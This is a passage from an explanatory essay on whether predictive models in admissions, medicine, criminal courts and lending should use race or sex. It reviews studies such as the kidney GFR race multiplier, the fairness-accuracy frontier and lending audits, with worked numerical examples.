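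Averaging out gender did better, but it unjustly penalised women by removing an advantage the model had given them. Even before the researchers added any prejudice, the model scored an application 0.67 points higher when they rewrote it as a woman's. Isley and colleagues think this came from the way the 1,000 numbers represented the documents, not from the officers' judgments, because it disappeared when they gave the model more detailed information.

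The researchers got the best results with 396 features they had chosen with the admissions staff, such as grades in particular courses, seniority at work and the strength of a recommendation. A language model scored each application on these features. A predictive model that used only these features selected the classes with the most women and the highest true scores. Adding the 1,000 numbers improved its predictions of the prejudiced scores but worsened its predictions of the officers' original scores, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem would suggest.

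The experiment was a favourable test because the features describe what admissions officers look for and the officers' own scores served as the truth. Choosing relevant features also doesn't remove bias from the label. Isley and colleagues point out that if women do more public service, scores prejudiced against them will give public service too little weight. Their method excludes group membership, so the model can't use it to correct this.

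### When someone else builds the model

Rambachan and colleagues' planner must also be the decision-maker. In practice, a regulator often decides which features are allowed, and a bank or hospital then builds the most accurate model it can from them. Liang, Lu and colleagues study this division of labour in *Algorithm Design* (2021; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2026). They call whoever controls the inputs the designer and whoever builds the model the agent.

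A group's error is the average loss from wrong decisions about its members. One outcome is better than another for every designer if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the two errors is no wider, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* is the set of possible outcomes that no other possible outcome improves on in this sense. Designers who disagree about how much fairness matters will prefer different points on the frontier, but none has a reason to choose a point off it.

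In this setting, extra information can widen the gap in error rates between groups. Liang and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups, red and blue, in which half of each group needs one decision and half needs the other. With no information, the agent gets half the decisions wrong in each group. A test then becomes available that is right for all red people but only 60% of blue people. If the agent uses it, the error rate falls to zero for the red group and 40% for the blue group. Both groups gain, but the gap between them rises from zero to 40 percentage points, so a designer who cares only about the gap would ban the test.

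A designer who can also use group identity can do better by adding random errors to red people's results until the test is only 60% reliable for them too. Both groups then have an error of 40%, which is lower than before and leaves no gap between them.

### Balanced and skewed inputs

Whether every designer should want group identity as an input depends on the other inputs. Suppose the designer uses only those other inputs to find two models, one with the lowest possible error for the red group and one with the lowest possible error for the blue group. The inputs are *group-balanced* if each group has a lower error than the other group under its own best model. They are *group-skewed* if the same group has the lower error under both models. The table gives invented errors for each case.

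| Model | Balanced inputs, red error | Balanced inputs, blue error | Skewed inputs, red error | Skewed inputs, blue error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for red | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Best for blue | 25% | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Group known, each group's best model | 10% | 15% | 10% | 25% |

With balanced inputs, a single model for everyone has to be a compromise. Suppose the designer chooses one with errors of 18% for red and 20% for blue. If the agent also knows each person's group, it can use the best model for each group. The errors fall to 10% and 15%, but the gap between them widens from 2 points to 5. A designer who objects can blur the information about red people until their error rises to 13%. The gap is then 2 points again, and both groups still have lower errors than under the compromise.

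The same argument works for every compromise. With balanced inputs, the worse-off group under a shared model always has a higher error than it could have. Group identity lets the designer reduce that group's error without raising the other's, which improves accuracy and narrows the gap. So banning its use makes every designer worse off, however much they care about fairness.

The argument fails when the inputs are skewed. Under the model that is best for blue people, their error is 25%, and knowing who is blue cannot reduce it. Group identity can reduce only the red error, which widens the gap, so a designer who cares mainly about the gap gains nothing from it. Excluding group identity is therefore worse for every designer exactly when the permitted inputs are group-balanced. With skewed inputs, a designer who cares enough about the gap may even accept higher errors for both groups to narrow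 it.

The proof assumes that the designer has the unusual power to blur or coarsen any input by a different amount for each group, and that the agent is better off with the blurred information than with none. In the balanced example, permitting race without blurring would reduce both errors but widen the gap from 2 points to 5, so a regulator who could only permit or ban race, and who cared mostly about the gap, might reasonably prefer a ban. Blurring also deliberately makes decisions about some people less accurate, which would be hard to justify to a patient whose illness the model missed as a result.

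Liang and colleagues reach a related conclusion about test scores in university admissions. When designers are allowed to use group identity, banning any other input that would change some decisions in each group makes all of them worse off. But when the law forbids using group identity, as it has for race in US college admissions since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, a designer who cares enough about fairness may want to ban test scores too.

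### Are real data balanced?

Liang and colleagues examined the health records of 48,784 patients from Obermeyer's study. They trained models without race to predict which patients would have more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year, and counted every wrong prediction equally. The model that was best for Black patients had an error rate of 4.2% for Black patients and 1.9% for white patients. The model that was best for white patients had error rates of 4.9% for Black patients and 1.8% for white patients. White patients had the lower error rate under both models, so the inputs were group-skewed, and the argument that banning race hurts every designer does not apply to these data.

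The result depends heavily on how the researchers counted errors. A model that predicted nobody would have so many illnesses would be wrong for 6% of Black patients and 2% of white patients, because serious illness was about three times as common among the Black patients. Much of the skew therefore comes from this difference in base rates. Inputs measured less accurately for one group can also cause skew, but these figures do not show that this happened here.

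In another dataset, with 101,766 hospital records of people with diabetes, the researchers predicted which patients would return to hospital. Error rates for men and women were almost identical, at about 39%, whichever group the model was best for, so there was almost no conflict between fairness and accuracy. When the researchers allowed a separate model for each group, designers who cared only about total accuracy or mainly about equality gained little in either dataset, while those with more moderate preferences benefited.

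Later work addresses some practical problems in measuring a frontier. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies the case where a builder has limited data, and gives conditions under which a linear regression is group-balanced. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers data in which the ideal labels are unobserved. This matters because Liang and colleagues measure errors against the recorded label. A hospital that measured errors against costs could conclude that its inputs were balanced and still underestimate the needs of its Black patients.

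### Auditing private users

An agent who wants the most accurate model may be mistaken but doesn't intend to discriminate, whereas some employers and lenders do. Rambachan and colleagues conclude that when a planner makes the decisions, the model should have every feature, including group membership. But when private firms make them, a regulator should let the firms use every feature that predicts the outcome except group membership, and should inspect how they use those features.

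When firms make decisions without algorithms, the regulator doesn't know which firms are prejudiced or which features predict good work. If it bans only the use of group membership, a prejudiced employer can still screen out members of the group with proxies, for example by marking down applicants who went to a particular school. If the regulator also bans those proxies, unprejudiced employers lose information that may help them find good workers. Because one set of rules has to cover every firm, some prejudiced employers will escape detection.

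An algorithm leaves evidence that a human judgment does not. With the firm's training data, training procedure and decision rule, an auditor can check whether attending a particular school predicts performance. If it does not, the regulator can forbid the firm from using that feature. In the model, this forces prejudiced firms to make the same decisions as unprejudiced ones with the same data and number of places, so discrimination falls to zero. Disclosing the decision rule alone is not enough, because the auditor would see that the firm marks down applicants from the school but would not know whether it has a good reason.

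This result of zero depends on strong assumptions. Rambachan and colleagues assume that group membership adds no information once the auditor knows all the other relevant features, so banning its use does not reduce accuracy. They also assume that firms and auditors have enough data to learn the true relationships, and that the regulator wants to stop prejudice but not to give the disadvantaged group any further help. In the red-car example, by contrast, race is needed to interpret another feature, so banning its use would lead even honest insurers to overcharge people.

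They also assume that the firm and the regulator agree on which outcome to predict, and they cite the health-cost score as a case where this assumption fails. An auditor who accepted cost as the right outcome could examine every line of the score's code, find that each feature predicted cost, and approve the score.

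## What happened when race was removed from medical formulas?

Doctors used race openly in formulas for decades, but since 2020 hospitals and professional bodies have removed it from many of them. Researchers have measured or modelled the effects, which go in opposite directions. The direction depends largely on whether the race term made a group look sicker or healthier, and on whether looking sicker gets a patient more care or less.

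### The kidney multiplier

The *glomerular filtration rate*, or GFR, is how fast the kidneys filter the blood. Measuring it directly requires an infusion and timed samples, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail.

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces how race came to be included in the estimate. In 1999, researchers studying diet and kidney disease found that Black patients had more creatinine in their blood than white patients of the same age, sex and measured GFR. The resulting equation for estimating GFR multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.21. In 2009, a larger study produced the CKD-EPI equation, which lowered the multiplier to 1.159.

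The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle on average, but the studies the 1999 paper cited for this used convenience samples and unvalidated measures of muscle. Staff in the diet study assigned race by looking at patients' skin. Many of the Black participants behind the 2009 figure came from one study of people with high blood pressure, nearly half of whom had incomes below $15,000 a year. In two groups of Europeans of African ancestry, the multiplier substantially overestimated kidney function.

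The difference in creatinine remains even if the explanation for it is poor. *Race, genetic ancestry, and estimating kidney function in CKD* (Hsu et al., 2021) found that estimates from creatinine without race were systematically wrong, even after adjusting for many other influences on creatinine. Here creatinine was a biased input and measured GFR was a sound label, which is normally a good reason to keep the attribute. The race correction's weakness was that it came from particular American patients, but doctors applied it to everyone they classed as Black.

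The multiplier mattered most near cut-offs. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated GFR falls to 20. A white patient with an estimate of 18 qualifies. With the multiplier, a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex has an estimate of 18 × 1.159, or about 20.9, and does not qualify until the unmultiplied figure falls to 17.3. If both patients lose two points a year, the Black patient starts to build up waiting time about 16 months later than the white patient.

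### Refitting the equation

In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a version of CKD-EPI that researchers had refitted without race. Refitting is different from striking out the multiplier, which would have applied the formula for non-Black patients to everyone. For a man whose creatinine, c, is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the two equations are:

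2009: GFR = 141 × (c/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, multiplied by 1.159 if he is Black

2021: GFR = 142 × (c/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For two 50-year-old men with a creatinine of 3.6, one Black and one white, the 2009 equation gives 21.5 for the Black man and 18.6 for the white man. The 2021 equation gives 19.7 for both. The Black man can now start building up waiting time, and the white man still can, though his estimated kidney function is slightly higher than before.

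When the equation's developers compared estimates with measured GFR in 4,050 people, the old equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function by a median of 3.7 points, and the new one underestimated it by 3.6. For everyone else, the median overestimate rose from 0.5 points to 3.9. The change therefore made the estimates less accurate for other patients and no more accurate for Black patients, who now tend to look sicker than they are instead of healthier.

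The total number of diagnoses falls because non-Black patients outnumber Black patients. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites a projection that 26.9 million American adults have chronic kidney disease under the new equation, compared with 29.6 million under the old one. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that 5.51 million non-Black adults could lose the diagnosis. He also argues that the old equation already led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. The developers' data only partly support this argument, because the old equation somewhat overestimated Black patients' kidney function.

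A lower estimate of kidney function can also put a patient at a disadvantage. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) notes that adjusting for race had helped more Black patients get metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors may withhold when kidney function looks poor. Other researchers had warned that removing the adjustment could lead hospitals to turn away more Black kidney donors and give some cancer patients lower doses of chemotherapy.

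A better blood test removes much of this conflict. Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also filter, and Hsu and colleagues found that estimates based on it needed no race term. In Black participants, the median error was only 0.33 points. *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease* reports that a race-free equation combining cystatin C with creatinine comes closer to measured GFR than the creatinine equation, with less difference between racial groups. But the cystatin C test costs more, and fewer laboratories offer it.

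### Giving back lost waiting time

From mid-2022, the national transplant network required race-free estimates of kidney function for patients joining the kidney waiting list. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that this did not help Black patients already on the list, whose waiting time might have started late.

A second rule took effect on 5 January 2023. According to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, transplant programmes had to find the Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed, recalculate their kidney function from past tests, and apply to have their lost waiting time restored. One patient told Good Morning America that the start of her waiting time had moved from April 2019 to 2015.

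Programmes needed race data to identify the candidates whose waiting times might need modifying. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, the network gave each programme a list of its current candidates recorded as Black. A hospital that had deleted race from its files when it stopped using race in the formula would not have known whose records to check.

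Khazanchi and colleagues studied the results using national data on 181,314 kidney transplant candidates. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* reports that 21,119 of them had gained a combined 51,061 years of waiting time by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that Black candidates' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. By the end of the study, 7,484 of the people who gained waiting time had received a kidney.

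The transplant rate for other patients did not change significantly. L. Ebony Boulware, who was not involved in the study, said this suggested that the policy had not harmed them. This is only partly reassuring, because kidneys from deceased donors are scarce and moving one person up the list moves someone else down. The total number of transplants was growing at the time, so other patients' rate might have risen more without the policy. But if the old formula had wrongly put those patients ahead, any such loss would correct that error.

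The remedy also missed many people, as fewer than one in three Black candidates gained waiting time. Some of the rest had not seen a doctor about their kidneys until the organs failed, so they had no earlier test to recalculate. Others may have had tests that nobody could find. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that of 274 eligible patients at one hospital, only 109 had gained time by April 2024, and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. The Alliance, an organ donation organisation, says that Black patients who joined the list after the programmes' January 2024 deadline remain eligible.

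### Missing family histories

In the kidney formula, the race term made Black patients look healthier. In a formula for colorectal cancer, it can do the reverse.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, started from the fact that patients' answers to doctors about cancer in the family are not equally reliable for every group. In an invented example, 200 people in each of two groups of 1,000 have a family history, which raises their cancer risk from 2% to 5%. Doctors record all 200 histories in the first group but only 100 in the second. People with no recorded history then have a risk of 2% in the first group and 2.33% in the second, because 100 of those in the second group do have a family history. A model that doesn't use group membership gives everyone with no recorded history a risk of about 2.2%, which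 is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

The real data covered 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the south-eastern United States, most of them recruited at community health centres. About 69% were Black and the rest were white. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know. However, they developed the disease slightly more often over the next ten years.

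Zink and colleagues built an unaware model from the features in an existing government risk tool, then an aware model that added race and let the effect of family history differ by race. In the unaware model, a family history multiplied anyone's odds of cancer by 1.26. In the aware model, it multiplied white participants' odds by 1.80 and Black participants' by 1.02, which is almost no effect. Among people without a recorded history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of white participants.

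The race-aware model was better calibrated for both groups, since the race-unaware model had underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants'. The two models ranked people by risk about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.606 for the unaware model and 0.613 for the aware one. But the choice of model made a large difference to who would get priority. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the unaware model and 74.4% under the aware one.

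Missing histories can explain only a small part of that shift. If 8.4% of Black participants had a family history, the same share as white participants reported, then about 2.7% of the Black participants without a recorded history would have had one. That would raise that group's average risk by only about 2%, far less than the 38% difference in odds. Zink and colleagues say that the higher odds probably have several causes, including unequal screening and access to care. Missing reports alone also cannot make a positive report useless for prediction. Some positive reports would have to be wrong too, or chance would have to play a part. The race term was useful in this cohort, but it was probably correcting mostly for causes of higher risk other than missing histories.

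There is good evidence elsewhere that family histories are recorded unequally. In *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022) examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients. In a Utah health system, 42.8% of white patients and 17.3% of Black patients had some information about cancer in the family on file, compared with 33.8% and 24.4% in a New York system. A race term fitted in Utah could therefore overcorrect in New York. In Utah, 40.0% of English speakers but only 18.4% of Spanish speakers had this information on file, a gap that a term for Black patients would not correct. Asking every patient the same questions would help more than any adjustment, though some patients won't know the answers.

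### Better calibration, worse decisions

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, followed 4,230 patients in southern California after surgery for the same disease. Within three years, the cancer returned in 9.5% of white patients and 13.8% of Black patients, with Hispanic and Asian patients in between. A model that predicts recurrence can help doctors decide whom to monitor closely.

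The model without race was well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for Black patients. Their calibration slope was 1.51 (1 is ideal), so the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Adding race and letting its effect vary with cancer stage brought the slope to 1.09.

The researchers then assumed that doctors would closely monitor anyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%. *Net benefit* credits a model for each recurrence it flags and penalizes it for each unnecessary flag. At a 5% cut-off, 19 unnecessary flags cancel out one recurrence caught. The figures below are percentages of the best possible net benefit.

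| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed, race left out | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, race included | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Flagged without recurrence, race left out | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| Flagged without recurrence, race included | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, race left out | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
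| Net benefit, race included | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Net benefit of monitoring everyone | 50.5% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer by several measures. Measured by net benefit, however, including race helped Hispanic and Asian patients but made decisions slightly worse for white and Black patients. For Black patients, the model with race caught a few more recurrences, but the additional false alarms outweighed them. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone would have been better than using either model.

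These differences are small, and the study included only 554 Black patients, so the results are not conclusive. Two more complex models, one of which fitted a separate equation to each group, ranked patients less accurately than the unaware model. With so few patients in each group, the extra weights probably fitted noise.

### Why accuracy may change few decisions

Coots and colleagues found a similar pattern in diabetes screening. Including race made risk estimates noticeably more accurate but brought little clinical benefit, because most people got the same recommendation with or without it, and the rest stood to gain or lose little from the change.

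The second reason follows from how a sensible cut-off works. Suppose that screening someone who has the disease brings a benefit B, and screening someone who doesn't has a cost C. For a person with risk p, the expected gain from screening is

pB − (1 − p)C = (B + C)(p − t), where t = C/(B + C).

Screening is worthwhile when a person's risk p is above t, so t is the right cut-off, and the gain from screening someone exactly at t is zero. Suppose t is 1.5% and a person's true risk is 1.8%, but a model that ignores race estimates it at 1.3%. The model wrongly leaves this person out, which loses 0.3 percentage points times (B + C). Missing someone with a risk of 10% would lose about 28 times as much, but adding or removing race rarely changes anyone's estimate that much.

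This argument equally weakens the case for including race in a screening tool and the fear that including it will do great harm. It doesn't apply to the kidney list, because the cut-off of 20 is an administrative rule and waiting time is still valuable to patients just above it. A patient with an estimate of 20.9 could lose months of waiting time over less than one point. Small losses can also add up across a large population, and they may all fall on one group.

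### The argument from decision theory

Manski and colleagues make the general case for using race. They imagine a doctor who wants the best expected health for each patient and knows how the risk of illness varies with their recorded features. As with Rambachan and colleagues' planner, an extra feature can only help, so leaving out race will usually hurt patients of every race.

Suppose a treatment does more good than harm only for patients whose risk is above 3%. Among patients with the same symptoms, the risk is 5% in one group and 2% in another group of equal size. A doctor who ignores race would estimate everyone's risk at 3.5% and treat them all, including the half who would be better off without treatment. If the second group's risk were 0.5%, the average would be 2.75%, and the doctor would treat nobody, which would harm the first group.

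This argument does not require race to be biological. Manski and colleagues accept that race may stand in for poverty, discrimination or poor access to care, and that measuring those directly might make it unnecessary. They also extend the model to an earlier period in which society can prevent illness. They conclude that society should tackle the causes of unequal health during that period, and that doctors should still use all the available information once a patient arrives.

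The argument holds only if the doctor knows the true risks, and estimates from a small study or a biased label can be wrong. The doctor in the model also treats each patient separately, whereas people allocating organs for transplant have to choose between patients.

### Race as a stand-in for biology

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones published an influential case against using race in medical formulas in 2020. They argued that racial categories are social and match genetic ancestry poorly, so a formula that uses them can make the effects of unequal treatment look like biological differences. They also warned that many adjustments for race make Black patients look lower-risk and so direct care away from them. One example was FRAX, a fracture-prediction tool with separate American versions for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian patients. It gives a Black woman a lower risk than a white woman with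 the same bone density and other features, so she may be less likely to receive treatment for weak bones.

Manski and colleagues report a reply from Kanis and co-authors, who defend FRAX. They argue that Black patients receive less treatment than others at the same predicted risk, and that researchers can measure this gap only if the predictions are accurate. That is a good reason to have accurate risk estimates for research, but it is less reassuring to a patient whose doctor considers only the lower risk estimate.

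The health economist Andrew Briggs grants that the best decision would use every feature associated with the outcome. But he argues that race stands in for many other things, most of them probably social, and that medicine is not free enough of bias to use it safely. The kidney multiplier supports his argument, because it began as a regression weight and doctors came to explain it as a fact about Black people's muscles. Zink and colleagues' results count against a general ban on using race, because their race term increased Black participants' priority for screening.

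Some of this disagreement is about aims. Manski and colleagues want the best expected outcome for each patient, while many of their opponents want smaller gaps between groups and will give up some accuracy to get them. Better data can help a hospital measure how much accuracy it gives up, but can't settle how much it should give up.

### What reviews of the evidence found

Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023), in *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, reviewed 58 studies for a US government agency. Seventeen of them measured the effects of 18 algorithms on racial gaps, and 14 of those algorithms did not use race. Eleven studies linked 13 algorithms to persistent or wider gaps.

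Formulas without race had mixed results for Black patients. Four illness scores that hospitals considered using to ration intensive care during emergencies, none of which included race, overestimated Black patients' risk of dying relative to white patients', which could have led to Black patients being denied a place in intensive care. But after transplant centres adopted a race-free score for allocating lungs, the share of patients who died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the list fell from 43.8% to 14.0% among Black patients and from 30.8% to 13.3% among white patients. The score ranked people by medical urgency and likely benefit, which may matter more than whether it included race. Most of the 17 studies only simulated decisions, and the reviewers rated every study's risk of bias as moderate or high.

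Lung function tests illustrate how one change can help and harm the same group. Older equations expected less lung capacity from Black people, so the same result looked closer to normal. In 2023, American and European lung specialists endorsed equations that average lung function across groups, much like the averaging out described earlier. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, collect estimates of the effects:

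| Decision | Estimated effect of the race-neutral equations |
|---|---|
| Compensation for lung damage | Eligibility doubles for Black adults and falls by 25% for white adults |
| Wait for a lung transplant | 4.3 days shorter for Black and Asian patients, 1.1 days longer for Hispanic and white patients |
| Jobs such as firefighting | More Black adults and fewer white adults disqualified |
| Surgery for lung cancer | Referrals of Black patients fall from 79% to 53% in hypothetical cases put to surgeons |

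An equation that makes patients look sicker helps those applying for compensation but can rule out an operation or a job, so no single equation can benefit patients in all of these decisions. Doctors could use different cut-offs for these decisions, since the old ones were set with race-specific results in mind.

Horsfall and colleagues also describe guidance from a panel of 14 experts, which advises against removing race before checking how that would affect the decision at hand. The panel separates decisions that doctor and patient make together from decisions that ration something scarce. The main concern in shared decisions is whether predictions are equally accurate for each group, while in rationing even an accurate prediction may lead to an unfair allocation.

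### Removals in 2025 and 2026

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reports that more specialties and institutions are giving up tools that adjust for race. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health system coalition ends use of race-based algorithms* reports that Philadelphia-area health systems have agreed to phase out race adjustments in tools for lung, kidney and obstetric care.

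Race-based tools are still in use elsewhere. The California Health Care Foundation says this is because clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control part of the process, and none of them can change it alone. It also warns that the spread of AI in medicine could build existing biases into more tools.

Kidney medicine has not finished the change either. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations urged a nationwide switch to race-free GFR estimates for decisions about medicines. Under the old waiting-list rule, errors in one direction were harmful, but with medicines, errors in either direction can harm patients. An estimate that is too high can lead to an overdose, and one that is too low can deny a patient an effective drug. Pharmacists therefore have more to gain from the cystatin C test than from another adjustment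 to the creatinine formula.

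## What have tests in courts, lending and education found?

Hospitals removed race from their formulas. Courts and lenders in the United States more often use scores that already leave out race and sex, so researchers test what would change if the scores included them. Adding sex to a court's risk score would lower many women's scores, and adding race to one lender's model would raise the interest Black borrowers pay.

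### Men and women with the same score

In Broward County, Florida, defendants receive COMPAS scores from 1 to 10 that do not take sex into account. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* compares these scores with re-offense rates. Among defendants who scored 7, more than 60% of men and fewer than 50% of women re-offended. Women who scored 7 re-offended about as often as men who scored 5, and this two-point difference persisted across the range of scores.

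A 2016 study by Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp examined the PCRA, a score that US federal probation officers use. According to Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, the study found that the PCRA strongly predicts arrests for both sexes but overestimates women's likelihood of re-offending.

A sex-blind risk score is less accurate for women than for men because most defendants are men. Suppose that four-fifths of the people who score seven are men, and that 61% of these men and 48% of the women re-offend. A sex-blind score gives them all the average risk of 58.4%, which is 10.4 points too high for the women and 2.6 points too low for the men.

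Ignoring sex also makes detention less effective. If a judge detains everyone with a score of seven or more, some of the detained women are less likely to re-offend than men with a six who go free. If 55% of those men would re-offend, the judge could release 100 women with a seven, detain 88 men with a six instead, and still stop about 48 people from re-offending, with 12 fewer people in jail. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that ignoring sex here amounts to discrimination against women. A longer version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, published in 2023 with three more co-authors, argues that limits on the use of protected characteristics typically lead to policies that are worse on every goal than some other available policy.

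### The objection to group averages

About 40 of the 88 men in that example would not have re-offended. The judge would release women with the same score but detain these men because of their sex, which they cannot change, and because of crimes that other men with that score tend to commit.

The usual reply is that every risk score relies on group averages. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests gets the average risk of others with that age and record, and he cannot change his age either. Leaving out sex does not avoid the problem, because women are then scored by an average made up mostly of men. People can still object to using sex in particular, because governments have long used it to restrict what people may do. A court could meet part of the objection by lowering women's scores and leaving men's unchanged. In the first example, this would correct the 10-point error but leave the smaller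 one.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that sentencing him with a risk assessment that took account of sex violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, writing that the use of gender promotes "accuracy that ultimately inures to the benefit of the justice system including defendants". Loomis was a man, so greater accuracy would not necessarily have benefited him. The court partly accepted the worry about averages and required that judges receive a warning that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.

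It did not decide whether using gender violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) quotes the US Supreme Court's 1976 test, which requires a classification by gender to be "substantially related" to important governmental objectives.

The same criminal record may predict less future crime for a woman than for a man, so the difference between women and men need not come from past discrimination. But if police are more lenient with women, re-arrest records understate women's offending, and a model that uses sex would partly reproduce that leniency. With race, the concern is that arrest records overstate Black defendants' offending. In Yang and Dobbie's New York data, a model that used race predicted higher risks for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same record, and biased policing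 may partly explain the gap. The case for using sex in these scores therefore does not apply to race.

### Three laws on gender and credit

In 2019, critics accused Apple's credit card business of discriminating against women. It had refused to raise one woman's credit limit and given her husband a limit 20 times higher, although her credit record was better. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, New York's financial regulator found no violation of fair-lending rules because the company had not used gender to develop its algorithms.

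Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, tested whether leaving gender out of lending models could itself disadvantage women. They trained models to predict default using public records of more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, a global online lender. Ovchinnikov (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, describes the three legal regimes the team simulated. Lenders can collect gender and use it in their models, as in Singapore; collect it but not use it as a feature in individual decisions, as in the European Union; or do neither, as in American non-mortgage lending.

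The researchers measured discrimination by comparing how often approved women and approved men repay. If the women repay more often, the lender may be holding them to a stricter standard. By this measure, discrimination was nearly 2.8 times as large when the lender could not use gender. The lender's profit also fell by about 0.25%, because it turned away women who would have repaid. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports that in one simulation, using gender would have reduced women's rejection rates by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged.

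INSEAD Knowledge explains the effect with an example: a woman with three years of work experience is as likely to repay as a man with five. A model that uses gender approves both and rejects men with three years. Without gender, the model has to treat everyone with three years alike, and because most past borrowers are men, it learns mainly from men and rejects the whole group. Reid and O'Callaghan's simulated hiring model failed for the same reason.

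Developers of machine-learning models can make this worse before training, when they create new features from the raw data and discard those that seem useless. Some features predict repayment well only in combination with gender. If time in the current job mattered for women but not for men, for example, a developer without gender data would find only a weak link with repayment and might drop the feature. Kelley and colleagues found that these choices of features, rather than the omitted-variable bias described earlier, drove discrimination in the machine-learning models. These models still discriminated less than traditional statistical ones.

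A lender that is allowed to collect applicants' gender but not to use it in decisions has some partial remedies. It can rebalance the training data by removing men's records or duplicating women's. In the example, the model would then approve everyone with three years of experience, including men who are bad risks, which would reduce both discrimination and profit. The lender can also use gender to choose how many variables the model should have, then fit their weights without it.

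A lender that operates in several countries can also train a second model in countries where collecting gender is legal and use it to guess the gender of applicants elsewhere. These guesses were up to 91% accurate, and using them reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. A lender that does this is effectively using gender, much as Lipton and colleagues warned.

The figure of 2.8 is less informative than it looks. Nearly tripling a gap of half a percentage point would still leave it below one and a half points. Repayment rates can also differ without any discrimination. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's exact risk of default and approves everyone below 10%. If most approved women have risks near 3% and most approved men near 8%, the women will repay more often even though the cut-off was the same for everyone. The change in women's rejection rates is more direct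 evidence that women lose from the ban.

### An audit of real loans

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied the repayment records of 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large American online platform made in 2019. They also had every variable the platform's model used to estimate risk. The platform approves and prices loans automatically, without using race or gender.

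They compared the annual return on loans to each group instead of repayment rates. A lender that prices risk correctly charges riskier borrowers more, so its returns should be similar across groups even if default rates differ. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender is overcharging that group.

The platform would not share its risk score, so the researchers used its variables to train two models of their own, one without race or gender and an "aware" model with both. The last two columns below show what would change if the platform switched to the aware model.

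| Borrowers | Annual return | Unaware model's estimate of risk | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | Too low | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | About right | +1 point | Little change |
| Men | 8.3% | About right | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 9.1% | Slightly too high | +1.5 points | Little change |

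The model without race and gender therefore disadvantaged women and favoured Black borrowers. It ranked borrowers by risk almost as well as the model that included them, with an AUROC of 0.665 compared with 0.667. A lender that looked only at AUROC would conclude that race and gender hardly mattered.

Coots and colleagues checked several other explanations for the differences in return. The platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, but Black borrowers and men brought in less even though they were among the riskiest groups. To test whether these borrowers brought in less because they shopped around more and accepted only good offers, the researchers estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. The differences remained. Among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white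 borrowers, and women less often than men. This suggests that the platform's own model made the same errors as the researchers' copy.

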